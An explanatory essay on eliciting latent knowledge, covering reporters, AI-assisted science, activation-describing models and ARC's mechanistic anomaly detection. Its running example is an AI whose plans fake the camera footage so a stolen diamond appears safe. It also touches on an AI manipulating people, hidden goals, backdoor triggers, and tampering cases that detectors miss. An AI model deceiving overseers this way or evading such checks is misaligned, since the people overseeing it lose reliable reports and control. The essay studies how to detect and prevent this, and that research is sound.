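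One could reply that the distinction is factual, because mirror-imaging changes what a dog can digest but nothing comparable about a diamond. A good predictor could predict this effect. But carrying the dog into another room also changes many facts about it, and something has to determine which changes count against "healthy". The owner could settle this case by asking whether the dog will be able to eat. The authors agree that this question would expose the plan, but they worry about an owner who doesn't think to ask it.

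### Can the reporter just stop?

One commenter thinks the puzzle arises because the write-up uses C inconsistently. At first, C contains only cases with an unambiguous answer. Later, the authors are surprised that a reporter could answer every case in C, but their examples are cases where the meaning of the question is itself in doubt. The commenter also points out that the assumption about useful computation becomes stronger as C grows. If C includes cases where nobody can say whether "the vault" still exists, there was never much reason to believe the assumption.

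Another commenter suggests letting the reporter answer "ambiguous". The reporter would have to recognise the easy cases, solve some clear but difficult ones, and decline to answer the rest. A system searching for plans could then choose one that clearly keeps the diamond safe, and nobody would have to decide whether a diamond is still the same one after a machine has taken it apart and rebuilt it. A similar proposal holds that every training set has a safe extension, containing at least whatever follows logically from the examples, and that the process would stop at that extension.

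The paper argues that a reporter must also know what people value to know when to stop. People have most reason to change a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so a reporter would have to know a lot about those goals to recognise this moment. The paper makes the same objection to letting a reporter decline any case unlike its training data. For example, if every pilot in training was either licensed and experienced or neither, the reporter could refuse to judge a pilot who was only one of these. But a diamond in a new position is also unlike the training data, and the reporter should still judge that case. The paper concludes that the reporter has to detect cases that are unusual "with respect to our values".

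They concede that rejecting mirror-imaging altogether would be reasonable. However, they don't see how a reporter would learn to do that while still accepting rotation, and a rule written for mirror-imaging wouldn't cover the next strange case. A ban on all very sophisticated plans would put careful developers at a disadvantage to less careful ones.

### Which assumption gives way?

Another group of objections is about information. Suppose two worlds agree on every label in the easy set but differ about some harder case. A reporter that must never give a false "yes" has to answer "no" to that case in both worlds. The authors reply that this argument would also prove ordinary machine learning impossible, since labelled pictures of cats and dogs never rule out every other way of sorting the pictures. That reply seems weak, because an ordinary classifier isn't required to avoid any one kind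 of mistake completely.

A weaker guarantee causes trouble when developers reuse the answers as labels. If each of the 48 new answers in the vault example had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 62%. One suggestion is to train separate reporters on cameras, microphones and laser scanners, and accept only the answers on which they agree. A commenter objects that the reporters could still make the same mistakes.

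Others argue that a reporter's own answers can't add information because they follow from data the developers already had. The authors agree that no process can learn more from the labels than an ideal reasoner would. But they note that many rounds might just be a slow way to do what such a reasoner would do at once, so how much the original labels determine remains an open question.

The assumption that the predictor does useful computation supplies some of the missing information. Suppose the developers already know which of 99 plans are safe and have one plan left to judge. If they are guaranteed that their predictor does useful computation, they can conclude that the last plan is safe without looking at it, because otherwise no conservative reporter could be helpful. With more plans left, they learn less from the guarantee, but they can always conclude that at least one of those plans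 is safe and that something in the predictor shows which.

This seems to be the assumption that fails. It is plausible for clear cases, where the owner has settled what "diamond" means and only needs evidence of where it is. New sensors can provide some of that evidence, and the predictor doesn't need information about why anyone wants a diamond. For the mirror-image dog, the predictor may already have all the relevant information, including that the dog will starve. More data won't show whether "healthy" applies, because people haven't yet decided. Until they do, there is no true answer for a function of the predictor's variables to compute, so the process doesn't extend to such cases.

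So the argument doesn't show that a translator of factual concepts must know what people value. It does make it less likely that a reporter could learn from a small set of easy cases exactly where the clear cases end. A cautious reporter doesn't need to find this limit exactly, since it can answer "no" well before reaching it, though it will then reject some harmless plans.

### Leaving the values to future selves

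Christiano and colleagues still have to explain how people could use factual answers to choose between plans. The obvious question, "how good are the consequences?", goes well beyond narrow elicitation. Answering it may also take concepts that people don't have yet, such as those needed to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

They suggest that a person judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours. Each plan the AI considers leads to a possible world with a version of that person in it tomorrow. If the AI locks the door tonight, perhaps the person has dinner and sleeps well, and if it doesn't, perhaps they miss a meal. The person asks the reporter plain questions about each version and picks the one they would most like to put in charge. Call this version H₁. H₁ then picks H₂ in the same way, H₂ picks H₃, and so on:

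person today → H₁ → H₂ → H₃ → … → last delegate

The AI predicts what each of these people would choose, so nobody has to wait for them to exist. After many steps, it predicts how much the last delegate would like each of today's possible actions and takes the one they would like best. By then the delegates have had time to grow wiser and learn concepts that the first person lacked. A person can also choose someone else as their delegate, such as when they are about to die or think another person would decide better.

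This approach could handle the case of the mirror-image dog. On the first evening the dog looks well, and its owner might happily put their next-day self in charge. A later self in this chain would know that the dog had died after the operation and would prefer that the AI had never performed it. None of these selves has to understand the chemistry or define "healthy".

The AI doesn't need to predict the last delegate's opinions in detail. People in the future will probably be unhappy if they are powerless, whatever else they want, so the AI can keep them safe, acquire resources for them and leave their options open. Christiano and colleagues expect that a power-seeking AI would have to plan through a long series of its own future copies in any case. They hope planning through a series of human delegates won't be much harder.

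The AI must still be able to do some basic reasoning about what people want. But it needs this as knowledge about people, just as it needs to know what thieves want, and the reporter doesn't have to use it to work out what "diamond" means.

The process depends on each day's choice being sound. If each choice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sending the process badly wrong without anyone noticing, the risk over 30 years is about 10%. Christiano and colleagues regard some such risk as unavoidable, because people without AI also decide each day what kind of person to become and hope that their later selves will judge well.

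### The ten-second advertisement

A harm that changes the person who is supposed to notice it is harder to detect afterwards than the dog's death. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a 10-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer whose only goal is more paperclips. Five years later, this person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing looks wrong from one day to the next. A system that relies on the person's later judgment will rate the advertisement as good for them.

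Narrow elicitation can't distinguish such a trick from noise, so Christiano and colleagues don't ask the reporter about manipulation. They rely instead on manipulation being rare, since it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. Before watching, the person has no strong preference between this advertisement and many others. The AI could consider all the futures that look equally good to the person today and average the opinions of the person's later selves in those futures.

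Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements. In 999 of the futures the person thinks a world full of paperclips is bad, which we can score as −1, and in the remaining one they love it, which scores +1. The average is

(999 × (−1) + 1 × (+1)) / 1,000 = −0.998

so the AI should avoid that world, although the person who saw the actual advertisement would have asked for it. Nobody had to discover how the advertisement worked.

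The marketer may have more than one way to persuade people, so the AI also has to consider what its opponents *could* have done. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can ask an AI such questions, even with a solution to ELK. A less capable AI might know that an opponent exists but be unable to work out what that opponent could do.

The AI itself might also manipulate people, since making future people delighted with their situation may be easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have people from one possible future judge another, so that the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a world easy to please. The proposal leaves several complications open, including that the judges may have different preferences from the people they are judging.

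Averaging can also give the wrong result. In Christiano and colleagues' example of air that slowly ruins people's judgment, most possible mixtures of gases do this and the ordinary one is the exception. An average over all of them would treat the ruined judgment as correct. They would let their preference for familiar conditions override the average. They don't want the AI to favour whatever would have happened by default, because somebody else may already have arranged the default.

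A rare conclusion can also be a good one. Suppose that one of 1,000 equally attractive books contains a sound argument that changes how its reader thinks animals should be treated. Averaging counts against this conclusion just as it counts against the paperclips. Because the argument is sound, readers in the other futures may eventually come across it too, which is less likely with an advertiser's trick, but that could take longer than the AI looks ahead. Favouring familiar conditions doesn't help either, since people have always lived with both books and salesmen. Telling the book from the advertisement requires a value judgment about which influences a person would approve of. The procedure that uses the reporter's answers needs this judgment, though the reporter itself doesn't.

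## Can the mismatch be avoided by asking something else?

So far the owner has asked about the diamond, and the answer is hard to find in a model that may have no simple counterpart of a diamond. People could instead learn the predictor's concepts and ask about those, or ask only whether the camera shows a diamond for the usual reason.

### Science with AI assistants

Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their picture of the world, including reading, arguing and running experiments. Their builder hopes that AI assistants could speed this up until people understand whatever the predictor understands. The assistants might be untrustworthy, and debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for preventing this. Roughly, developers train an AI only on tasks that it can keep splitting into subtasks until people can check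 the smallest ones directly. ARC assumes that all of this works and that the assistants describe their discoveries as honestly as they can.

An assistant might then teach the vault's operator an obscure fact about transistors that can be used to corrupt the camera's memory. The operator could stage such an attack and label it correctly, but a reporter that imitated someone who hadn't learned the fact would mislabel it.

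The plan fails if training a model to know something takes less computation than having assistants explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take much more computation to train. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and the developers can use 10 more for science. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would take 1,000 units, people will learn only part of it. A reporter can imitate someone who has learned that part. It will get every training case right, then miss any tampering that depends on what people haven't learned.

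This shows only that the gap between the two *could* be that large. Some tampering may be easy to explain, and AI assistance would help in those cases even if it didn't solve the worst case.

### Searching for better beliefs

Imitative generalization drops the requirement that people discover the new knowledge by doing science. Developers define a space of possible changes to a person's model of the world. They train an AI to predict what forecasts a person would make after adopting a given change, z, with assistants to help. Then they search for the z that gives the best forecasts, which one can write as

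choose z to maximise the sum of log P(what happened, given the situation and a person who has adopted z)

As an invented example, suppose the vault's camera goes dark on one night in ten. The loss below is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the person gave to what happened, so lower is better:

| The person's model | Probability given to what happens | Loss per night |
|---|---|---|
| The original one | 10% on dark nights, 90% on others | 0.47 bits |
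| The original one, plus a rule that damp air causes the fault | 99% | 0.014 bits |
| A new one, made entirely of unfamiliar variables | 99.9% | 0.0014 bits |

The damp-air rule is the kind of change ARC hopes for, because it adds a rule without changing "diamond" or "robber". But the search selects the new model instead. Someone who adopts that model can predict the footage very well but can't use it to label whether the diamond is there.

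Requiring every change to keep a variable called "diamond" wouldn't be enough, since the variable could come to stand for something else.

### Waiting for it to click

People who have such a model can still examine it as it runs. ARC hopes that the right match with familiar things would then "click into place", but it has no account of what the click consists of. It would be enough for Christiano and colleagues to be convinced that a team of people, or a large group of AI debaters, could in principle run a full procedure for recognising a correct match. They don't expect anyone to have time to run it.

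A feeling of recognition isn't enough, because a human simulator is good at producing answers that people find coherent. One might also want independent evidence, as in the decipherment of Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece. Michael Ventris proposed in 1952 that the language was an early form of Greek, and many words then made sense. More convincing evidence came from a newly excavated tablet, on which the words his system read as "tripod" stood next to drawings of tripods. The vault's owner also has pictures to check a match against, but they come from the camera footage, which a robber can falsify.

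So people still have to decide when to accept a match, and nobody has said what should count as sufficient evidence for one.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn a model's concepts. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

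Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for vectors that might represent concepts. They kept a vector only if they could teach its concept to another AI agent and if the vector contained information that human games lacked. They then illustrated each concept with chess positions and AlphaZero's solutions to them. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions before and after a learning phase, and all four did better afterwards.

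This is encouraging because nobody had to know the concepts in advance. Schut and colleagues call the human study small and preliminary. It also had no untaught group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice with this kind of puzzle.

There may be plenty left to learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess model in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They found that its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

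Teaching people an AI's concepts would be harder in the vault case. In chess, even a strange new idea is about pieces and squares that both AlphaZero and a grandmaster can identify. A predictor with a messy ontology might have no such common ground with humans. The filter for teachable concepts would also discard the concepts that most concern ARC if another AI couldn't learn them from examples.

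A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may also play it for a different reason. In chess this hardly matters, because the players can continue the game and see whether the move was good. But if the vault's owner learns to pick the same plans as the predictor's search, it matters a great deal whether those plans keep the diamond safe or only make it look safe.

### New words for new concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They argue that people should invent words for the machine concepts they need to learn and the human concepts they want to teach machines. A useful new word has to be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise.

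As a proof of concept, they made one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. These examples show that a new word can give people better control of a model. Because people already understood length and variety, the examples don't show that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a new word.

Suppose researchers find a recurring state in the predictor that seems to matter for the vault, and call it "glorp". The owner can now ask whether a plan is glorp, and the reporter can answer without translating anything into older concepts. But the owner still wants a diamond, so someone has to find out whether glorp plans are good ones. They might check 500 of them and find that the diamond was safe every time. But they could only use cases that people can check, so the result wouldn't show whether "glorp" means that the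 diamond is safe or that people will think it is.

### Models that describe activations

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the researchers ran a suspect model on a prompt and fed its activations to an oracle, whose answers revealed the suspect model's goal and a secret word. Oracles trained on narrow tasks could generalise well to very different ones, and more varied training data improved them further.

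An oracle is close to what ARC means by a reporter, and its training needs questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, don't. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, a "verbalizer" turns an activation h into a text z, and a "reconstructor" turns the text back into an activation, AR(z). Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

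so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation.

This objective doesn't tie the words to their usual meanings. If both models swapped "safe" and "stolen" everywhere, the verbalizer would write "stolen" for a safe diamond, the reconstructor would read it back correctly, and the loss would stay the same. The English meanings have to come from what the models knew beforehand and from how training begins. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the developers first train both models on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. This makes the descriptions readable, but because the summaries contain what a reader would get from the text, the verbalizer starts out rather like a human simulator.

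A good reconstruction can also hide a false statement. Suppose an activation consists of 100 independent features of equal size, and the text gets 99 right and reverses the one for tampering. The usual score is the cosine between the original and the reconstruction, which would be

(99 − 1) / 100 = 0.98

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) rescales this score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance were 0.5, the text would still score 0.96. The paper cites the developers' warning that nothing in the method's objective forces the text to be faithful. It therefore audits claims one at a time, including 1,517 from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, checking whether each is true of the activation. A claim could pass this audit but be false about the world if the model was mistaken. Being true of the activation is the right standard for ELK, because an honest reporter is allowed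 to share the predictor's errors.

More training doesn't reliably fix the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the explanations make verifiably false claims about the model's input at a rate that doesn't fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but contained more unsupported details.

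Chen traces part of this to the scoring. Suppose an activation is a single number, and one description fits −1 and +1 equally well, while another fits every value between −1.73 and +1.73 equally well. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they get the same score even though they convey different things. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on three families of models, it was about as useful as the original and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

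### Translation or plausible description?

A fluent answer about the diamond could be a translation of the predictor's state, or just what anyone who had seen the footage would say. The simplest check is to withhold the activations and give the describing model only the original input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this for datasets from earlier work and found that, on some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the model could get from the input alone.

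Even if the description gets worse without activations, that doesn't prove translation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. Such an oracle depends on the activations but reports only what a reader of the text could have said. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests its own method of reading out concepts by keeping the list of candidate phrases fixed, swapping in a different internal state, and checking whether the ranking of the phrases changes accordingly. A method that fails this test isn't reading the state, but a method could pass by reading only the part of the state that records the text's content.

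The most informative tests use cases where the model's internal state supports a different answer from the one a reader would give. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests of whether an autoencoder can reveal latent knowledge and detect when a hint has misled a model or when a model has silently made something up. Using several layers and positions was one of the changes that improved the autoencoder's results. Every test score rose early in training, but some later fell.

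If, according to the description, someone has taken the diamond from the vault, but the footage would convince any viewer that it was safe, then the description didn't come from a human simulator. It might be a translation or an invention, but little is lost by rejecting the plan if there are others to choose from. A description that agrees with the footage is harder to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If 10 of 1,000 plans involve tampering and an oracle detects 9 of them, the remaining one may have the best footage of all the plans, in which case the search will select it.

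As with probes, a tool that passes all these tests has passed only on questions whose answers people could check.

### Asking for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano set out for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, is the test with π described earlier. Developers collect cases in which people trust that the diamond is safe. They explain why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in those cases, then flag any new case that the explanation doesn't cover. They don't try to describe the model's state.

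The explanation has to account for why the predictor forecasts a pattern of millions of pixels that shows a diamond, with views from different cameras that agree and a stone that hardly changes from one moment to the next. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation, which refers only to the network's weights and the inputs it receives. It may be true that the predictor makes this forecast because its developers trained it to match reality, but that explanation would apply just as well to a correct forecast of faked footage.

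To decide whether to flag a case, let f(x) be 1 if the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in case x, and 0 otherwise. In a new case x\*, the question is how much of

f(x\*) − (the average of f over the trusted cases)

the usual reasons account for. If the diamond looks safe in 60% of trusted cases and in the new one, the difference is 0.4. The test flags the case if the usual explanation covers little of that.

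This method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The predictor might reach its forecast in a strange way for an everyday scene, or in a normal way for a bizarre one.

### Who chooses the trusted cases?

The owner no longer has to find how the predictor represents the diamond, but must supply cases in which the diamond is safe. Suppose the developers think that tampering occurred in fewer than 0.1% of these cases and set the allowance ε, described earlier, at that level. If the true share is 0.2%, an explanation that leaves out tampering covers only 99.8% of cases, less than the required 99.9%. Tampering then counts as one of the usual reasons, so the test does not flag it.

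A larger allowance causes the opposite problem. If the diamond looks safe for any of 1,000 equally common reasons, an explanation can leave out any one of them and still cover 99.9% of cases. With ε at 0.1%, the test would flag every new case that depends on only one of those reasons. ARC gives a similar example with a billion kinds of object permanence and considers the problem manageable. Developers could reduce ε, which requires cleaner data, or have the AI choose plans that make the diamond look safe for roughly the usual mix of reasons.

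So people have to judge how clean their data is, and they can't do this with the sensors alone. Choosing only very simple cases lets them be more confident that the data is clean, but it also makes a useful plan more likely to look abnormal.

### Easier versions

The Alignment Research Center suggested practising on problems where researchers know the reasons for a model's behaviour. They could train a model to behave normally on clean data and differently in response to a secret trigger, then try to detect when the trigger is responsible. Or they could look at a language model writing a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The text would be the same whether the model lacked that knowledge or had it and predicted that the character would not.

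Christiano thought such projects were better targets for experiments than ELK itself, because existing models posed hard anomaly detection problems but not hard instances of ELK.

### When the right plan is unusual

A commenter called Vaniver responded to the Alignment Research Center's proposal by saying that the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons". In Vaniver's view, people want a powerful AI because it can stop robberies that nobody has stopped before.

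David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, criticized its research agenda in a 2025 series titled *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He suspects that even a somewhat different drill in the robber's hands might set off a false alarm, while others at ARC expected that only something more outlandish would. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much, because nobody has a working algorithm or even an idea of what one would look like. An ARC researcher who replied listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most.

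ARC's proposed remedy, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Researchers would ask what the predictor would forecast if only some of the planned actions took place. Half a defence may lose the diamond, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. Half-finished tampering may leave the cameras contradicting each other:

| The plan | What half of it would produce | Flagged? |
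|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors and trap the robber | Perhaps an empty pedestal on both cameras | No |
| Fake the footage from both cameras | A diamond on one camera and an empty pedestal on the other | Yes |
| Hire someone to fake both | Two faked cameras or none | No |
| Protect the diamond and both cameras from a robber who attacks all three | One protected camera and one that the robber controls | Yes |

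The last two verdicts are wrong. For the case of the hired accomplice, ARC proposed removing parts of the *explanation*, such as the fact that this person will fake the second camera, instead of removing actions. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence may depend on gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether removing that fact would make the forecast incoherent. He also pointed out that the number of possible subsets grows exponentially (a plan with 40 actions has over a trillion), though he expected a smarter search could deal with this. He knew of no solution for the robber who attacks the cameras.

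### Replacing the judge with a slower model

Someone must also decide how different a reason has to be to count as abnormal. ARC often avoids this decision by assuming that developers have a slow model they trust and want to use a fast one they don't. An anomaly is then any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The test has to predict this disagreement without running the slow model.

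Matolcsi doubts that this helps. As he understood the plan, researchers would look for parts of the two models that play the same role. He imagines a fast model that is a strong chess network and a slow one that works through every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the slow model's calculation. This is in effect another ontology mismatch, between the two models.

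### What ARC is betting on now

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether a new instance has the same explanation. It says the plan is most likely to fail at finding explanations, because there is no simple intuitive reason to think that step is feasible.

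Matolcsi's criticism adds to this worry. A model that writes "Obama" after "Barack" has learned a fact about its data, which nobody can derive from the model's workings. If an explanation is allowed to assume such facts, it might also assume that the model always behaves well, and that assumption could conceal a plan to misbehave later.

In a 2026 reply on the same page, ARC says its position has changed. It now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to take for granted only facts about the data, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, because representing it takes very few of a model's parameters. The claim that the model always behaves well wouldn't qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers Matolcsi more clearly, but it leaves ARC with far more to explain.

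The results so far concern much simpler systems. According to a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, one of the best results is a method that estimates the average outputs of networks with random weights better than random sampling does. These networks haven't learned anything about diamonds or cameras.

In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about rejoining the organisation as executive director, Christiano says he thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for everything a network computes. He gives less than even odds that they can be found with little more effort than training the network took. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still believes that explanations would let developers train a model on the causes of what the sensors show, but ARC has spent little time on this use recently because he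 expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck.
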